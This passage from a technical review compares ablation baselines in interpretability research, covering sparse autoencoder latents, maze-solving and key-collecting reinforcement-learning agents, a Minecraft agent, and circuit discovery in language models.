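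The pairs arise because latents can't be negative. In the example of the coordinate between 100 and 102, an SAE could use a bias of 100 and a single latent averaging 1. It could also use a bias of 101 and two latents, one for the distance above 101 and one for the distance below. Only one of them would be active at a time, and if the values are evenly spread, their combined activation would average 0.5. Training that penalizes large activations therefore favors the pair. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, likewise derives opposite pairs from the training objective for a solvable case where all the data lie on one line. The dictionary thus introduces the split into two latents, although the line itself is present in the network.

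### Removing half of a line

Ablating one latent of a pair removes only half of the signal. The upper latent is the one for values above 101. The table shows how ablation changes two values of the coordinate and gives the average squared error over all values between 100 and 102.

| Ablation | 101.8 becomes | 100.4 becomes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the upper latent to zero | 101 | 100.4 | 0.17 |
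| Set the upper latent to its mean, 0.25 | 101.25 | 100.65 | 0.10 |
| Set both latents to zero | 101 | 101 | 0.33 |
| Project out the direction from the origin | 0 | 0 | 10,201 |

Setting the upper latent to zero stops later layers from distinguishing 101.2 from 101.8, but they can still distinguish 100.2 from 100.8. The edit can only lower the coordinate, so its average falls from 101 to 100.75. Even if the edit has little effect, the network may still depend heavily on the lower half of the line.

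Setting both latents to zero removes all the variation and leaves the coordinate at its mean, because the bias holds the whole offset in this example. If the bias were 100.5 instead, zeroing both latents would leave the coordinate at 100.5, and setting the coordinate directly to a chosen reference value would be better.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether some dense latents affect the model's confidence about the next token. These latents lie along directions with almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. The researchers set the hidden state's value along each latent's direction to that of the decoder bias instead of zero, which is the shifted removal described above with b as the reference point. This affects both latents in a pair, so they tested only one from each pair.

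The researchers measured the change in entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Some of the latents changed entropy much more than 50 randomly chosen latents did, and one had an especially large effect. The effect shrank when the researchers held the scaling factor of the next normalisation step fixed, so much of it came from rescaling the rest of the hidden state. The reference point therefore matters, because measuring from the origin would also have removed the bias's share of the hidden state's length, which could have caused some of the entropy change. The researchers didn't report a comparison with zero.

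A one-way push can also appear when researchers ablate latents that aren't known to form pairs. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had a version of Gemma 2 label 800 statements as true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. Subtracting the contributions of 16 latents changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "true" 710 times and "false" 90 times. But the ablation also changed a larger share of the "true" answers (12%) than of the "false" ones (4%).

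Tiwari and colleagues explain that these latents supply evidence for "true", which the ablation removes. That evidence could vary between statements, or it could be a constant push towards "true" on all of them. Mean ablation could distinguish these two possibilities, because it would keep a constant push but remove any variation.

### Latents that cancel one another

Delisle and Tan compared several baselines on the same latents. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models in which massive activations put most of the variance, up to 99.9%, along a single direction. SAEs trained from different random starting points used different sets of latents, typically 38–106, to reconstruct this direction.

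They then ranked latents by how much ablating each one raised the loss, and counted how many of the top 50 had a close match in a second SAE. A match suggests that a latent reflects something in the model rather than an accident of one training run. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 with a match under each baseline.

| Model | Zero | Mean | Resample at every token | Resample only where active | All latents, for comparison |
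|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 58.1 |

For every model in the table except GPT-2, the resampling tests covered only a selection of the latents.

Replacing these latents with zero or with their mean gives nearly the same result because most of them are usually inactive. In GPT-2, the extreme hidden states occur at 1.4% of tokens. About 63 of the 64 active latents at those tokens contribute to the dominant direction, compared with about 3 at ordinary tokens. The mean of such a latent over all tokens is close to zero, as it is for a massive activation. Resampling at every token usually inserts a zero too, but occasionally inserts a huge value where the latent should be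 inactive.

Resampling only where the latent is active replaces one large value with another, which preserves the latent's usual level at those tokens. In GPT-2 and Llama, most of the top 50 latents were then ones that reappear in other SAEs. Pythia-1.4B improved much less, so a better baseline doesn't always solve the problem. The comparison is only indirect evidence about dense latents, because most of the latents that cause the problem fire rarely.

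Ablating one of these latents can do damage even if the dominant direction barely changes. Suppose the SAE builds a vector of length 100 along the dominant direction from two latents with unit-length decoder vectors. Each decoder vector has a component of 0.2 along the dominant direction, and the two have opposite perpendicular components. Each latent then needs an activation of 250 to supply half of the 100, and the large perpendicular parts cancel. Ablating one latent leaves the other's perpendicular part uncancelled.

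Removing both latents causes a squared error of 100², or 10,000. Removing only one causes a squared error of 250², or 62,500, because nothing then cancels the other latent's sideways part. In an opposite pair, by contrast, removing one latent does less damage than removing both, because the two are active at different times.

Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that is perpendicular to the dominant direction, one latent at a time. This reproduced 97.5% of the total effect of removing whole latents in GPT-2 and 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B. But when they ablated Qwen's 50 latents together, removing the perpendicular parts raised the loss by only 1.98, while removing the parts along the dominant direction raised it by 4.43. The individual ablations had mostly measured the effect of breaking the cancellation between latents, and the joint ablation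 showed how much the model depends on the dominant direction.

To fix this, they kept the dominant direction out of the dictionary by subtracting it from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. No latent then had to supply the direction, and ablating a single latent could not remove it. With this change, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

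## Which channels carry an agent's goal

An agent is a network that chooses actions. Researchers can look for the components it relies on to pursue a goal by ablating parts of the network and checking whether the agent still goes where it went before.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each possible move.

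### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

An earlier team had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right block of five by five squares. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The mouse has to choose at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner.

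A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels (or feature maps), each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it.

They then replaced all 11 channels with their activations from a different maze and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

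Both replacements keep the channels' usual levels and combine information about another maze's walls with 117 channels from the original maze. They differ only in whether the inserted cheese location is right. The 11% is therefore an estimate of the effect of everything except location, and the other 29 percentage points come from location.

Zero ablation alone would have removed the cheese's location, any information about walls and the channels' usual activation level at once. If it had changed the action in 40% of mazes, the researchers couldn't have said how much of that change came from losing the cheese's location.

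The 29 points measure the effect of a false cheese location rather than a missing one, so they still don't measure how much the mouse relies on these channels. The action may also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the channels' importance, for example because the false cheese lies in the same direction from the decision square as the real one, or because the mouse was heading for the corner anyway.

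Other channels may still carry the true location. Mini and colleagues found evidence for this when they tried to steer the mouse. Setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze. They scored the steering by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the target. This score averaged 0.647 over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695, but moving the cheese itself worked better still. They concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese, which ablating the 11 channels would leave intact.

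A false location can also change which goal the mouse pursues. When the inserted activations came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

### Averages over the whole maze

Mini and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 30 mazes, with 11 randomly chosen channels as a control. They measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square, not just the decision square.

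| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the location increased the effect for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the random ones. However, when the location was right, 70% of the effect remained, compared with about a quarter at the decision squares. The measure probably explains part of this gap, because averaging over every square dilutes large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a choice.

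Resampling the cheese-tracking channels also had more effect than resampling the random ones when the cheese stayed in the same place. If the cheese-tracking channels carried only the cheese's location, this should have had no effect. Turner, Mini and colleagues suggest that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions, in an earlier blog post on the same project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere. For channel 52, which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06%.

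### Zero in a channel with both signs

The first clue to channel 55's role came from a zero ablation. Turner and colleagues set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, which made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese and caused no other visible change.

Zero is a fairly mild replacement here because the channel is positive near the cheese and negative elsewhere. But zeroing it both removes the positive patch and raises the negative background to zero.

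The next part of the network receives these values by two routes. One begins with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so a zeroed channel is equivalent there to a channel that is negative everywhere, as it might be in a maze without cheese. The other route skips the ReLU and carries the values forward unchanged, so raising the background to zero can affect later layers.

Turner and colleagues replaced the channel's negative background values with a constant and set a positive activation at a chosen place. This steered the mouse about as well as changing the single activation did. The result suggests that the mouse's route depends little on variation in the background, but it doesn't show whether the background's level matters.

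These experiments don't allow a direct comparison of baselines, because the researchers judged the zero ablation by eye and the resampling by average changes in probability. Repeating the 200-maze test with the 11 channels set to zero and then to their averages would allow a comparison of those two baselines. If zeroing changed many more actions than averaging did, the difference would show how much the mouse's behaviour depends on the channels' usual levels.

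### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried to remove the cheese's effect on the whole layer. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference between the layer's activations. They then subtracted this "cheese vector" from the activations wherever the mouse went.

If a(p) is the activation with the mouse at square p, and s is the starting square, the edited activation is

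a(p, cheese) − [a(s, cheese) − a(s, no cheese)]

At the starting square, the edited activation is exactly a(s, no cheese), so the edit is a counterfactual ablation. At other squares, the edited activation matches the activation without cheese only if the cheese contributes the same amount wherever the mouse is. Otherwise, the edit shifts the activation by a fixed amount and leaves all the variation from square to square in place.

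Over 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to choose the path to the cheese. It often, but not always, behaved as it would in a maze with no cheese. The vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made the mouse's movements partly incoherent, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the result.

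Adding the cheese vector did not change how often the mouse chose the cheese. Turner and colleagues suggest that the network already registers the cheese, so a stronger signal makes no difference. Testing only addition might have made this direction look irrelevant.

### When zeroing improves the agent

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 blog post, studied the last convolutional layer of the same network, where activations follow a ReLU and so are never negative. A high total activation in channel 121 means "go up", which was usually correct during training. When the cheese was in its usual region and the total at the decision square was above 30, the cheese was up in 99.5% of cases. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was above 30, the mouse still went up in 95% of cases, but the cheese was up in only 39%.

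The author then placed the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, compared with 40% before. So a component can have a large ablation effect because it leads the agent away from the intended goal.

Zero is close to this channel's normal values, since its activation often totals only 1 or 2. But low totals usually occur when up is the wrong way. In mazes with the cheese at the bottom, zeroing the channel may therefore both remove a misleading signal and insert a constant that suits those mazes. Mean ablation would insert a moderate push upwards instead, and might improve the mouse's success less. The 12-point gain is specific to zero ablation in these mazes.

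Another channel in this layer, channel 7, ranges from about 20 to 55, so according to the post, zeroing it makes little sense. If its values were evenly spread over that range, setting it to zero would cause about 15 times the squared error of setting it to its mean. This weakens another of the post's experiments, which zeroed 16 important channels together. The mouse's movements changed considerably, though it still went to the cheese in the example maze. Some of the change may have come from removing the channels' average values.

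### Filters that push in one direction

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, built a maze agent in which removing components always removes an offset. Instead of passing one weighted sum through a ReLU, each channel of its convolutional layers multiplies two weighted sums, p and q. If the two sets of weights have equal length, the product splits into two parts:

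p·q = (p + q)²/4 − (p − q)²/4

The first part is never negative and the second is never positive. With p = 3 and q = 2, the two parts are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. With q = −2 instead, they are 0.25 and −6.25, which add up to −6. Each part pushes the output in only one direction, so its average can't be zero unless the part is always zero. If p + q follows a normal distribution around zero, removing the first part causes 1.5 times the squared error of replacing it with its average.

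Oozeer and colleagues removed these parts, which they call eigenfilters, and tested the agent on 20 mazes. After they removed all the eigenfilters from the last convolutional layer, the agent could still solve mazes but needed more steps. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel restored its full performance. This had to happen because each channel has only two, so keeping both leaves the layer unchanged.

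The more informative test kept only one eigenfilter per channel in every layer. The agent still solved mazes but made some wrong moves. The researchers tested only removal, not mean replacement, so some of these errors could come from losing the other eigenfilter's average contribution rather than from losing information about the maze.

### One set of channels for several targets

The mouse has only one object to find, but in Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze, an agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open a series of locks and reach a gem. Another group of researchers trained a smaller network, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, on this game until it almost always succeeded.

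One experiment tested for channels that responded to particular objects by replaying the same walk through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all four objects. The channels' averages rose and fell together along the walk, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers, but their levels depended on the object.

The levels also changed during a game. In one channel of the last convolutional layer, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. Once the agent collected an object, the activations around it jumped to near zero.

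To test whether the level affected the agent's choice of target, the researchers built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The unaltered agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it took the green key first in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8, it took the red key first in 52%. The agent could still find its way around, although it more often collected nothing at the extremes.

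This edit is the reverse of mean ablation, because it changes the level and keeps the variation. The agent's choice of target therefore depends on the level, which mean ablation could leave in place. For example, replacing the activations with a mean computed from the opening moments of many games would keep the level that normally goes with pursuing the blue key.

Larger positive shifts in the level don't move the agent's target in order from the green key to the red key to the gem. In the last convolutional layer, the best shift for the red key was negative, which the researchers can't fully explain. In an earlier layer, a shift of only +0.3 led the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. The gem was the agent's first choice in up to 50% of runs with shifts to the first layer, but in only 3% with shifts to the last convolutional layer.

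### Zero as "nothing left to collect"

The researchers then set activations to zero in three of the cross's four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm in every test, although it could still enter the others. When the researchers shuffled the objects between arms, the agent avoided the zeroed regions whichever objects were there. Setting 13 of the layer's 32 channels to zero was enough to produce this result every time.

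The researchers describe this as removing the signal that marks a region as worth visiting. But a region's value is also normally near zero after the agent has collected its object. Zero therefore probably signals that nothing is left to collect there, which was false in these tests.

An agent that merely lacked information about three arms might still explore them. The experiment shows only what the agent does when the activations in those arms look as if it had already finished with them. Zero was within the normal range of these channels, but it still gave the agent false information.

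The negative values raise another problem, because they mean the researchers must have recorded these activations before any ReLU. If a ReLU came immediately afterwards, it would turn both −12.6 and 0 into 0, so replacing one with the other would have no effect on the agent.

The effect has two likely explanations. The values may also reach later layers by a route that skips the ReLU, as they do in the mouse's network. Or the regions may have contained some positive activations, which an average of −12.6 doesn't rule out, and the zeroing removed those too. In that case, the positive activations would guide the agent, and the visible negative pattern would be a by-product.

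The same reasoning applies to the flat shift. Adding 4.8 to an activation of −12.6 gives −7.8, which a ReLU would still turn into zero. If every route passed through a ReLU, the shift could work only by raising activations that were above −4.8.

A researcher could test this by setting only the negative activations in a region to zero. If the agent still avoided the region, the negative values would have to matter. If it didn't, the original result would have come from removing the positive values.

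### What other baselines would insert

No experiment in this section compares zero, mean and resampled replacement on one agent with the same measure. For the key-collecting agent, we can use the reported levels to infer roughly what value each method would insert, though this inference is not an experimental result.

Suppose the channel that rises from −12.6 to −0.8 does so in four stages of equal length, one for each object, with evenly spaced levels. The levels would then be −12.6, −8.7, −4.7 and −0.8, and average −6.7. The table gives the squared error from replacing the channel's level during the first or last stage, assuming the level is constant within each stage.

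| Replacement | What the inserted level normally goes with | Error in the first stage | Error in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A game with nothing left to collect | 159 | 0.6 |
| Average over the whole game | A game about half finished | 35 | 35 |
| Resample from a different stage | Whichever stage the sample came from | 72 | 72 |
| Resample from the same stage | The correct stage | 0 | 0 |

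Zero is the worst replacement for this channel at the start of the game and almost the best constant at the end. Zeroing the channel throughout a game could make it seem vital at first and unimportant later, even if the network used it in the same way all along. The channel is always active in the first stage but not in the last, so whether it counts as an always-active feature depends on the stage of the game.

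The average over the game isn't neutral either. It corresponds to a point between the second and third stages, so inserting it at the start might lead the agent to skip the blue key. The agent could then seem to have lost a goal when it had switched to another one. Resampling from a different stage would cause the same kind of confusion, but the false stage would vary between draws.

Only the resample from the same stage keeps the level that goes with the current target. It would still insert another maze's layout, so it might send the agent towards the place where that maze had its blue key. It would therefore test whether the agent uses the channel to locate objects. The resample from a different stage would also test whether the agent uses the channel to choose between them. Comparing the two would isolate the effect of the stage, much as Mini and colleagues isolated the effect of the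 cheese's location.

These results all come from one small network in one game, and most come from a single checkpoint, a copy of the network saved at one point in training. The general pattern of negative activations appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed. In separate tests, the researchers changed one channel at one place in the maze, and most of the edits that redirected the agent used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Zeroing regions gives stronger evidence because these channels are often at zero anyway.

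### A goal or a fact about the world?

A reader of Turner and colleagues' blog post asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode where the cheese is. They replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they mean the part of the network that draws the mouse to a location that changes when the cheese moves. They also said several channels encode the cheese's location but seem to push the mouse toward the cheese under slightly different conditions.

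The resampling experiment can't settle this question. If the channels supplied only the location and the rest of the network supplied the tendency to go there, a false location would redirect the mouse in the same way.

The flat shift changed the key-collecting agent's target without moving any objects, but it may have done so by making later layers respond as if the agent already had the blue key. An agent that still had to collect every key in order would then go for the green one. In both agents, the ablations show which activations affect the choice of destination, but not whether they do so by changing the agent's goal or the information it acts on.

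### A Minecraft agent

In one larger agent, the choice between zero and mean replacement seemed to matter little. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter network that plays Minecraft. VPT learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from rewards for progress towards making a diamond pickaxe.

They recorded 15 seconds of play in which the agent mistook a villager standing under leaves for a tree and attacked it. They then replayed the 300 frames and overwrote each of the network's 8,192 attention outputs in turn, making about 2.5 million edits in total. They report noticing no large differences between zero and mean ablation, though they give no figures, and used zero for simplicity.

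An earlier study replaced whole attention heads in VPT with their means and found that one head in the first attention layer markedly affected whether the agent attacked. Jucys and colleagues zeroed single outputs and found that the most influential ones in that layer, at the frame they show, belonged to the same head. This is modest evidence that mean and zero ablation identify the same component.

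One possible reason for the agreement is that the outputs have averages near zero. The paper's plot of one head's outputs can't confirm this, because it shows z-scores, which subtract each output's average. Another is that a single output, one of 128 in a head, has too little influence for the choice of baseline to matter.

Jucys and colleagues also found that overwriting a single output had a meaningful effect only when the agent was uncertain what to do. With a tree right in front of it, the agent often attacks with a probability above 99.99%. An ablation that lowers the log-odds of attacking, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 would reduce a probability of 50% to 27%, but a probability of 99.99% only to 99.97%. When the agent is this certain, replacing an output with zero or with its mean could have quite different effects inside the network and still produce almost the same action probabilities.

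They checked this by measuring changes in log probability and saw almost the same pattern. Log probability can change a lot even when the probability of attacking stays close to 0%, but near 100% it barely changes, just like the probability itself. A comparison of baselines would be more sensitive if it used log-odds, or only frames where the agent is uncertain.

Measuring complete games instead would take a lot of computing time. The agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so games with the same starting point can turn out differently. One game takes about 15 minutes to compute, and Jucys and colleagues estimate that each ablation would need hundreds or thousands of games to detect a change in behaviour. The results could also differ from those for single actions. In the earlier study, ablating the influential head changed the scores for attacking but didn't affect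 how well the agent completed its task.

Jucys and colleagues also ablated the agent's memory by resetting it to its initial state at every step. The agent barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and never crafted anything. They take this as evidence that memory matters to the agent. But the initial state normally occurs only at the start of a game, when the agent's usual first move is to go to the nearest tree. So the reset may have signalled at every step that the game had just begun, as well as removing information about the past.

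In another test, they overwrote the memory by showing the agent 128 frames of solid red, the most it can remember. After the normal picture returned, the probability of attacking recovered within a few frames, but the probabilities of moving the camera took much longer. Red frames have a different drawback, since the agent would never see them in a normal game. Inserting the memory from another game at the same stage would avoid both problems and keep the agent's place in the task, while removing what it remembered about its own surroundings.

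## How often the baseline changes the ranking of components

Unlike the Minecraft study, several studies of language models report results for the same analysis under two or more baselines. Changing the baseline can change the size of the effects, the ranking of the components, or the researchers' conclusion. If three heads have effects of 10, 6 and 2 under one baseline and 5, 3 and 1 under another, only the size has changed. If the second baseline gives 5, 1 and 3, the ranking has changed too, but a researcher who only wants to know which head matters most would reach the same conclusion.

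### Similar damage from the same heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports close agreement between zero and mean ablation. The researchers ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. On simpler arithmetic, it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The differences between the two methods are no larger than the variation between random samples of the questions, which had standard deviations of 4 to 9 points. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by about 6% on GSM8K and did not lower it on arithmetic.

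Mean ablation keeps each head's offset, so most of the damage probably came from losing the heads' variation. But the study used zero ablation everywhere else, so the comparison covers only one set of heads, which the researchers had already chosen. We can't tell from it whether ranking heads by mean ablation would give the same top five or the same order.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training text, evaluated its selected heads with mean ablation, then repeated the evaluation with zeros. Removing the selected heads still hurt performance. Keeping only the selected heads and ablating all the others gave less consistent results with zeros. In one Llama model, a comparison set labelled "near-zero" retained about 44% of the full model's accuracy by itself, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only about 4%. The paper suggests that other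 heads may duplicate the work of the kept ones, or may normally interfere with it. Zero ablation therefore supported the claim that the selected heads matter, but made it harder to tell which heads are sufficient.

### A ranking that depends on the baseline

*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares four baselines on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For each baseline, it ranks the 141 heads of GPT-2-small other than the three main name heads and measures how well the ranking picks out the eight backup heads described earlier. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

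| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Matched Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth in that effect after removing the main heads | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The first row shows a real change in ranking. There are 1,064 ways to pair a backup with another head, so a rise from 0.603 to 0.753 means that at least 160 of these pairs changed order. The scores varied by less than 0.02 between sets of prompts, so sampling noise doesn't explain the rise.

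This does not show that the mean is the best baseline. The backup heads do little while the main heads work, so a good measure of importance in the intact model might rank them low. A baseline could also raise the score by damaging the model in a way that happens to involve these heads. The mean was calculated over all token positions, but the model's prediction was measured only at the last one, so part of the effect may come from inserting a value that is unusual at that position.

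For the second row, the researchers ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and subtracted the first effect from the second. All four baselines identified the backup heads well with this measure. The subtraction may help because damage from the inserted value itself occurs in both measurements and partly cancels. Using the same random draw in both measurements also removes a source of disagreement. However, the result covers one well-studied circuit, and similar scores don't mean that the four rankings are identical.

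Li and Janson's comparison on the same task also found that rankings depend on the baseline, with zero ablation agreeing least with counterfactual ablation.

### One top layer, and two ways to rank it

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) tested how GPT-2-small recalls facts, such as who owns a company. They divided the model into 24 parts, the attention layer and the feed-forward layer in each of its 12 blocks. They replaced each part's output at the last token with activations from similar prompts, averages or zeros. They scored each replacement by the average squared change in the right answer's lead over a wrong one, divided by twice the variance of that lead across prompts.

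| Replacement | First feed-forward layer | Tenth attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a similar prompt | 0.170 | 0.038 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

The effects differ in size, but the feed-forward layer has the larger effect in every row. It also ranks first among the 24 parts under both resampling and mean ablation.

Guo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of this component's rank under zero ablation. A note to their comparison with mean ablation also ranks it first under zero ablation, but the main text ranks it ninth. The conflict probably comes from the measure used. In an appendix, they rank components under zero ablation by the average drop in the correct answer's lead, and the first attention layer and the ninth feed-forward layer rank highest.

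Average drop and average squared change can rank components differently even when the baseline stays the same. Suppose zeroing one layer raises the lead by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average drop is 0, and the average squared change is 4. If zeroing a second layer always lowers the lead by 1, both figures are 1, so the second layer ranks above the first by average drop but below it by average squared change.

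When the researchers kept only the two top-ranked parts and zeroed the other 22, the model answered 70.0% of questions correctly with the pair chosen by resampling and 57.4% with the pair chosen by zeroing. The intact model answered 91.2% correctly. The two rankings also used different measures, so we can't attribute the whole gap between the pairs to the baseline.

Zero ablation also did less damage than mean ablation here, the reverse of what the linear formula predicts. Guo and colleagues describe mean ablation as gentler, but their figures show the opposite for both layers. The later layers must therefore respond nonlinearly. The mean may act as a misleading signal in a way that an absent contribution does not.

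### Circuits found and tested with different baselines

Automated searches can return different circuits when only the baseline changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran such a search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using a fast approximation to each connection's ablation effect. As baselines, they used an overall mean, a separate mean for each position, and counterfactual activations. We can work out how many connections the circuits share from their sizes and reported overlaps.

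| Task | Mean | Mean by position | Counterfactual | Connections in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a date range | 28 | 33 | 16 | The mean circuit shares 14 with the by-position circuit and all 16 with the counterfactual one |
| Choosing the right name | 7 | 6 | 7 | The by-position circuit shares 2 with each of the others |
| Matching a verb to its noun | 24 | 22 | 25 | The counterfactual circuit shares all 24 with the mean circuit and 21 with the by-position one |

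The baseline therefore hardly matters for verbs, but it changes most of the circuit for names. Other choices can matter just as much. On the name task, keeping the counterfactual baseline but taking the median of each connection's scores over the prompts, instead of the sum, produced the same six connections as the by-position mean.

Choosing different prompts also changes the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the same dataset, two of the resulting circuits shared on average 56% of their combined connections across three models and three tasks. The mean and counterfactual circuits for date ranges share 57%, so the difference between them is not clear evidence of a baseline effect. The name circuits also explain the model poorly, because their answers differed from the model's on 69–82% of prompts.

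The choice of baseline can also affect the score of a finished circuit. Miller and colleagues took a published circuit for the name task, ablated everything outside it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads, not individual connections. Switching from heads to connections had a larger effect, raising the average score from the published 87% to nearly 150%. A score above 100% means that the preference for the right name was stronger with everything outside the circuit ablated than in the full model.

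Miller and colleagues found that the baseline mattered more in a small model that completes the documentation of computer programs. The original researchers had tested their circuit by resampling heads, and it chose the right word 58% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better with means than with resampled values. They point out that the original researchers might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had used means.

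In the sports example, by contrast, the original conclusion stood despite the fall from 33% to 0%. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to isolate a complete circuit. Ablating the circuit, rather than everything outside it, destroyed the model's performance under both baselines.

Zhang and Nanda had earlier compared resampling with adding random noise to the representations of the input's words. Miller and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda's warning that noise, like zeros, can push a model well outside its normal range. When Méloux and colleagues increased the amount of noise in GPT-2-small, the circuits changed, and their stability varied most at a moderate noise level of about 0.2.

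The most extensive evidence that conclusions can stay the same when the baseline changes comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers six tasks and five models. It tests whether ablating a task's own circuit of heads and feed-forward layers damages that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With zero ablation, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points for circuits from one search method and 5.4 for circuits from another. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

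This is evidence that the conclusion holds when the baseline changes, but it doesn't show that the baseline never affects which components a search selects, because both search methods scored components using altered inputs, whatever value the researchers inserted afterwards. The choice of search method had a large effect on the circuits found. Two circuits for the same task from different methods overlapped by 23%, less than the 56% overlap between two circuits for different tasks from the same method.

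### Did these components have large offsets?

Most of these studies don't report the components' offsets, which makes it hard to apply their results to always-active components. If the offsets were small, agreement between zero and mean ablation doesn't show that the two would also agree when offsets are large.

The grammar study discussed in the first section is an exception, and its two baselines agreed closely only in models with averages near zero. But *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* describes the replacement value as the mean over all units in all layers, which may be one number for the whole model. If so, individual units could still have large offsets that cancel in the average. For example, one unit fixed at +10 and another fixed at −10 would give a mean of zero, and inserting that mean would be the same as zeroing both.

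The ablation results give some indirect evidence. If the first feed-forward layer in Guo and colleagues' study had supplied an offset that later layers badly needed, zeroing it should have done far more damage than replacing it with its mean, but it did less. For the five maths heads, zeroing did only slightly more damage. These components may have had offsets, but the model's performance didn't depend heavily on them. By contrast, replacing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B did damage only when the replacement was zero.

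The agreement between zero and mean ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is harder to interpret. Feed-forward layers make up a large share of its circuits, including over 90% of the components that one search method found in the two Gemma models. In Llama models, one or two early layers create the massive activations. If every task's circuit included such a layer, replacing its output with either zero or an average over all tokens would damage every task. The two methods could then agree because both had removed the same offset. Ruling this out would require a separate average for each position.

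One of the tiny compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues studied reads a string of letters and, at each position, calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One connection carries information to an attention head, but the head uses only the token's position, which is the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, which leaves the position information unchanged.

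### What else can look like a baseline effect

Backup components can make results differ between baselines if zeroing a head triggers its backups but resampling it does not. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing GPT-2-small's three main name heads raised the eight backups' direct contribution to the right name's lead from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57.

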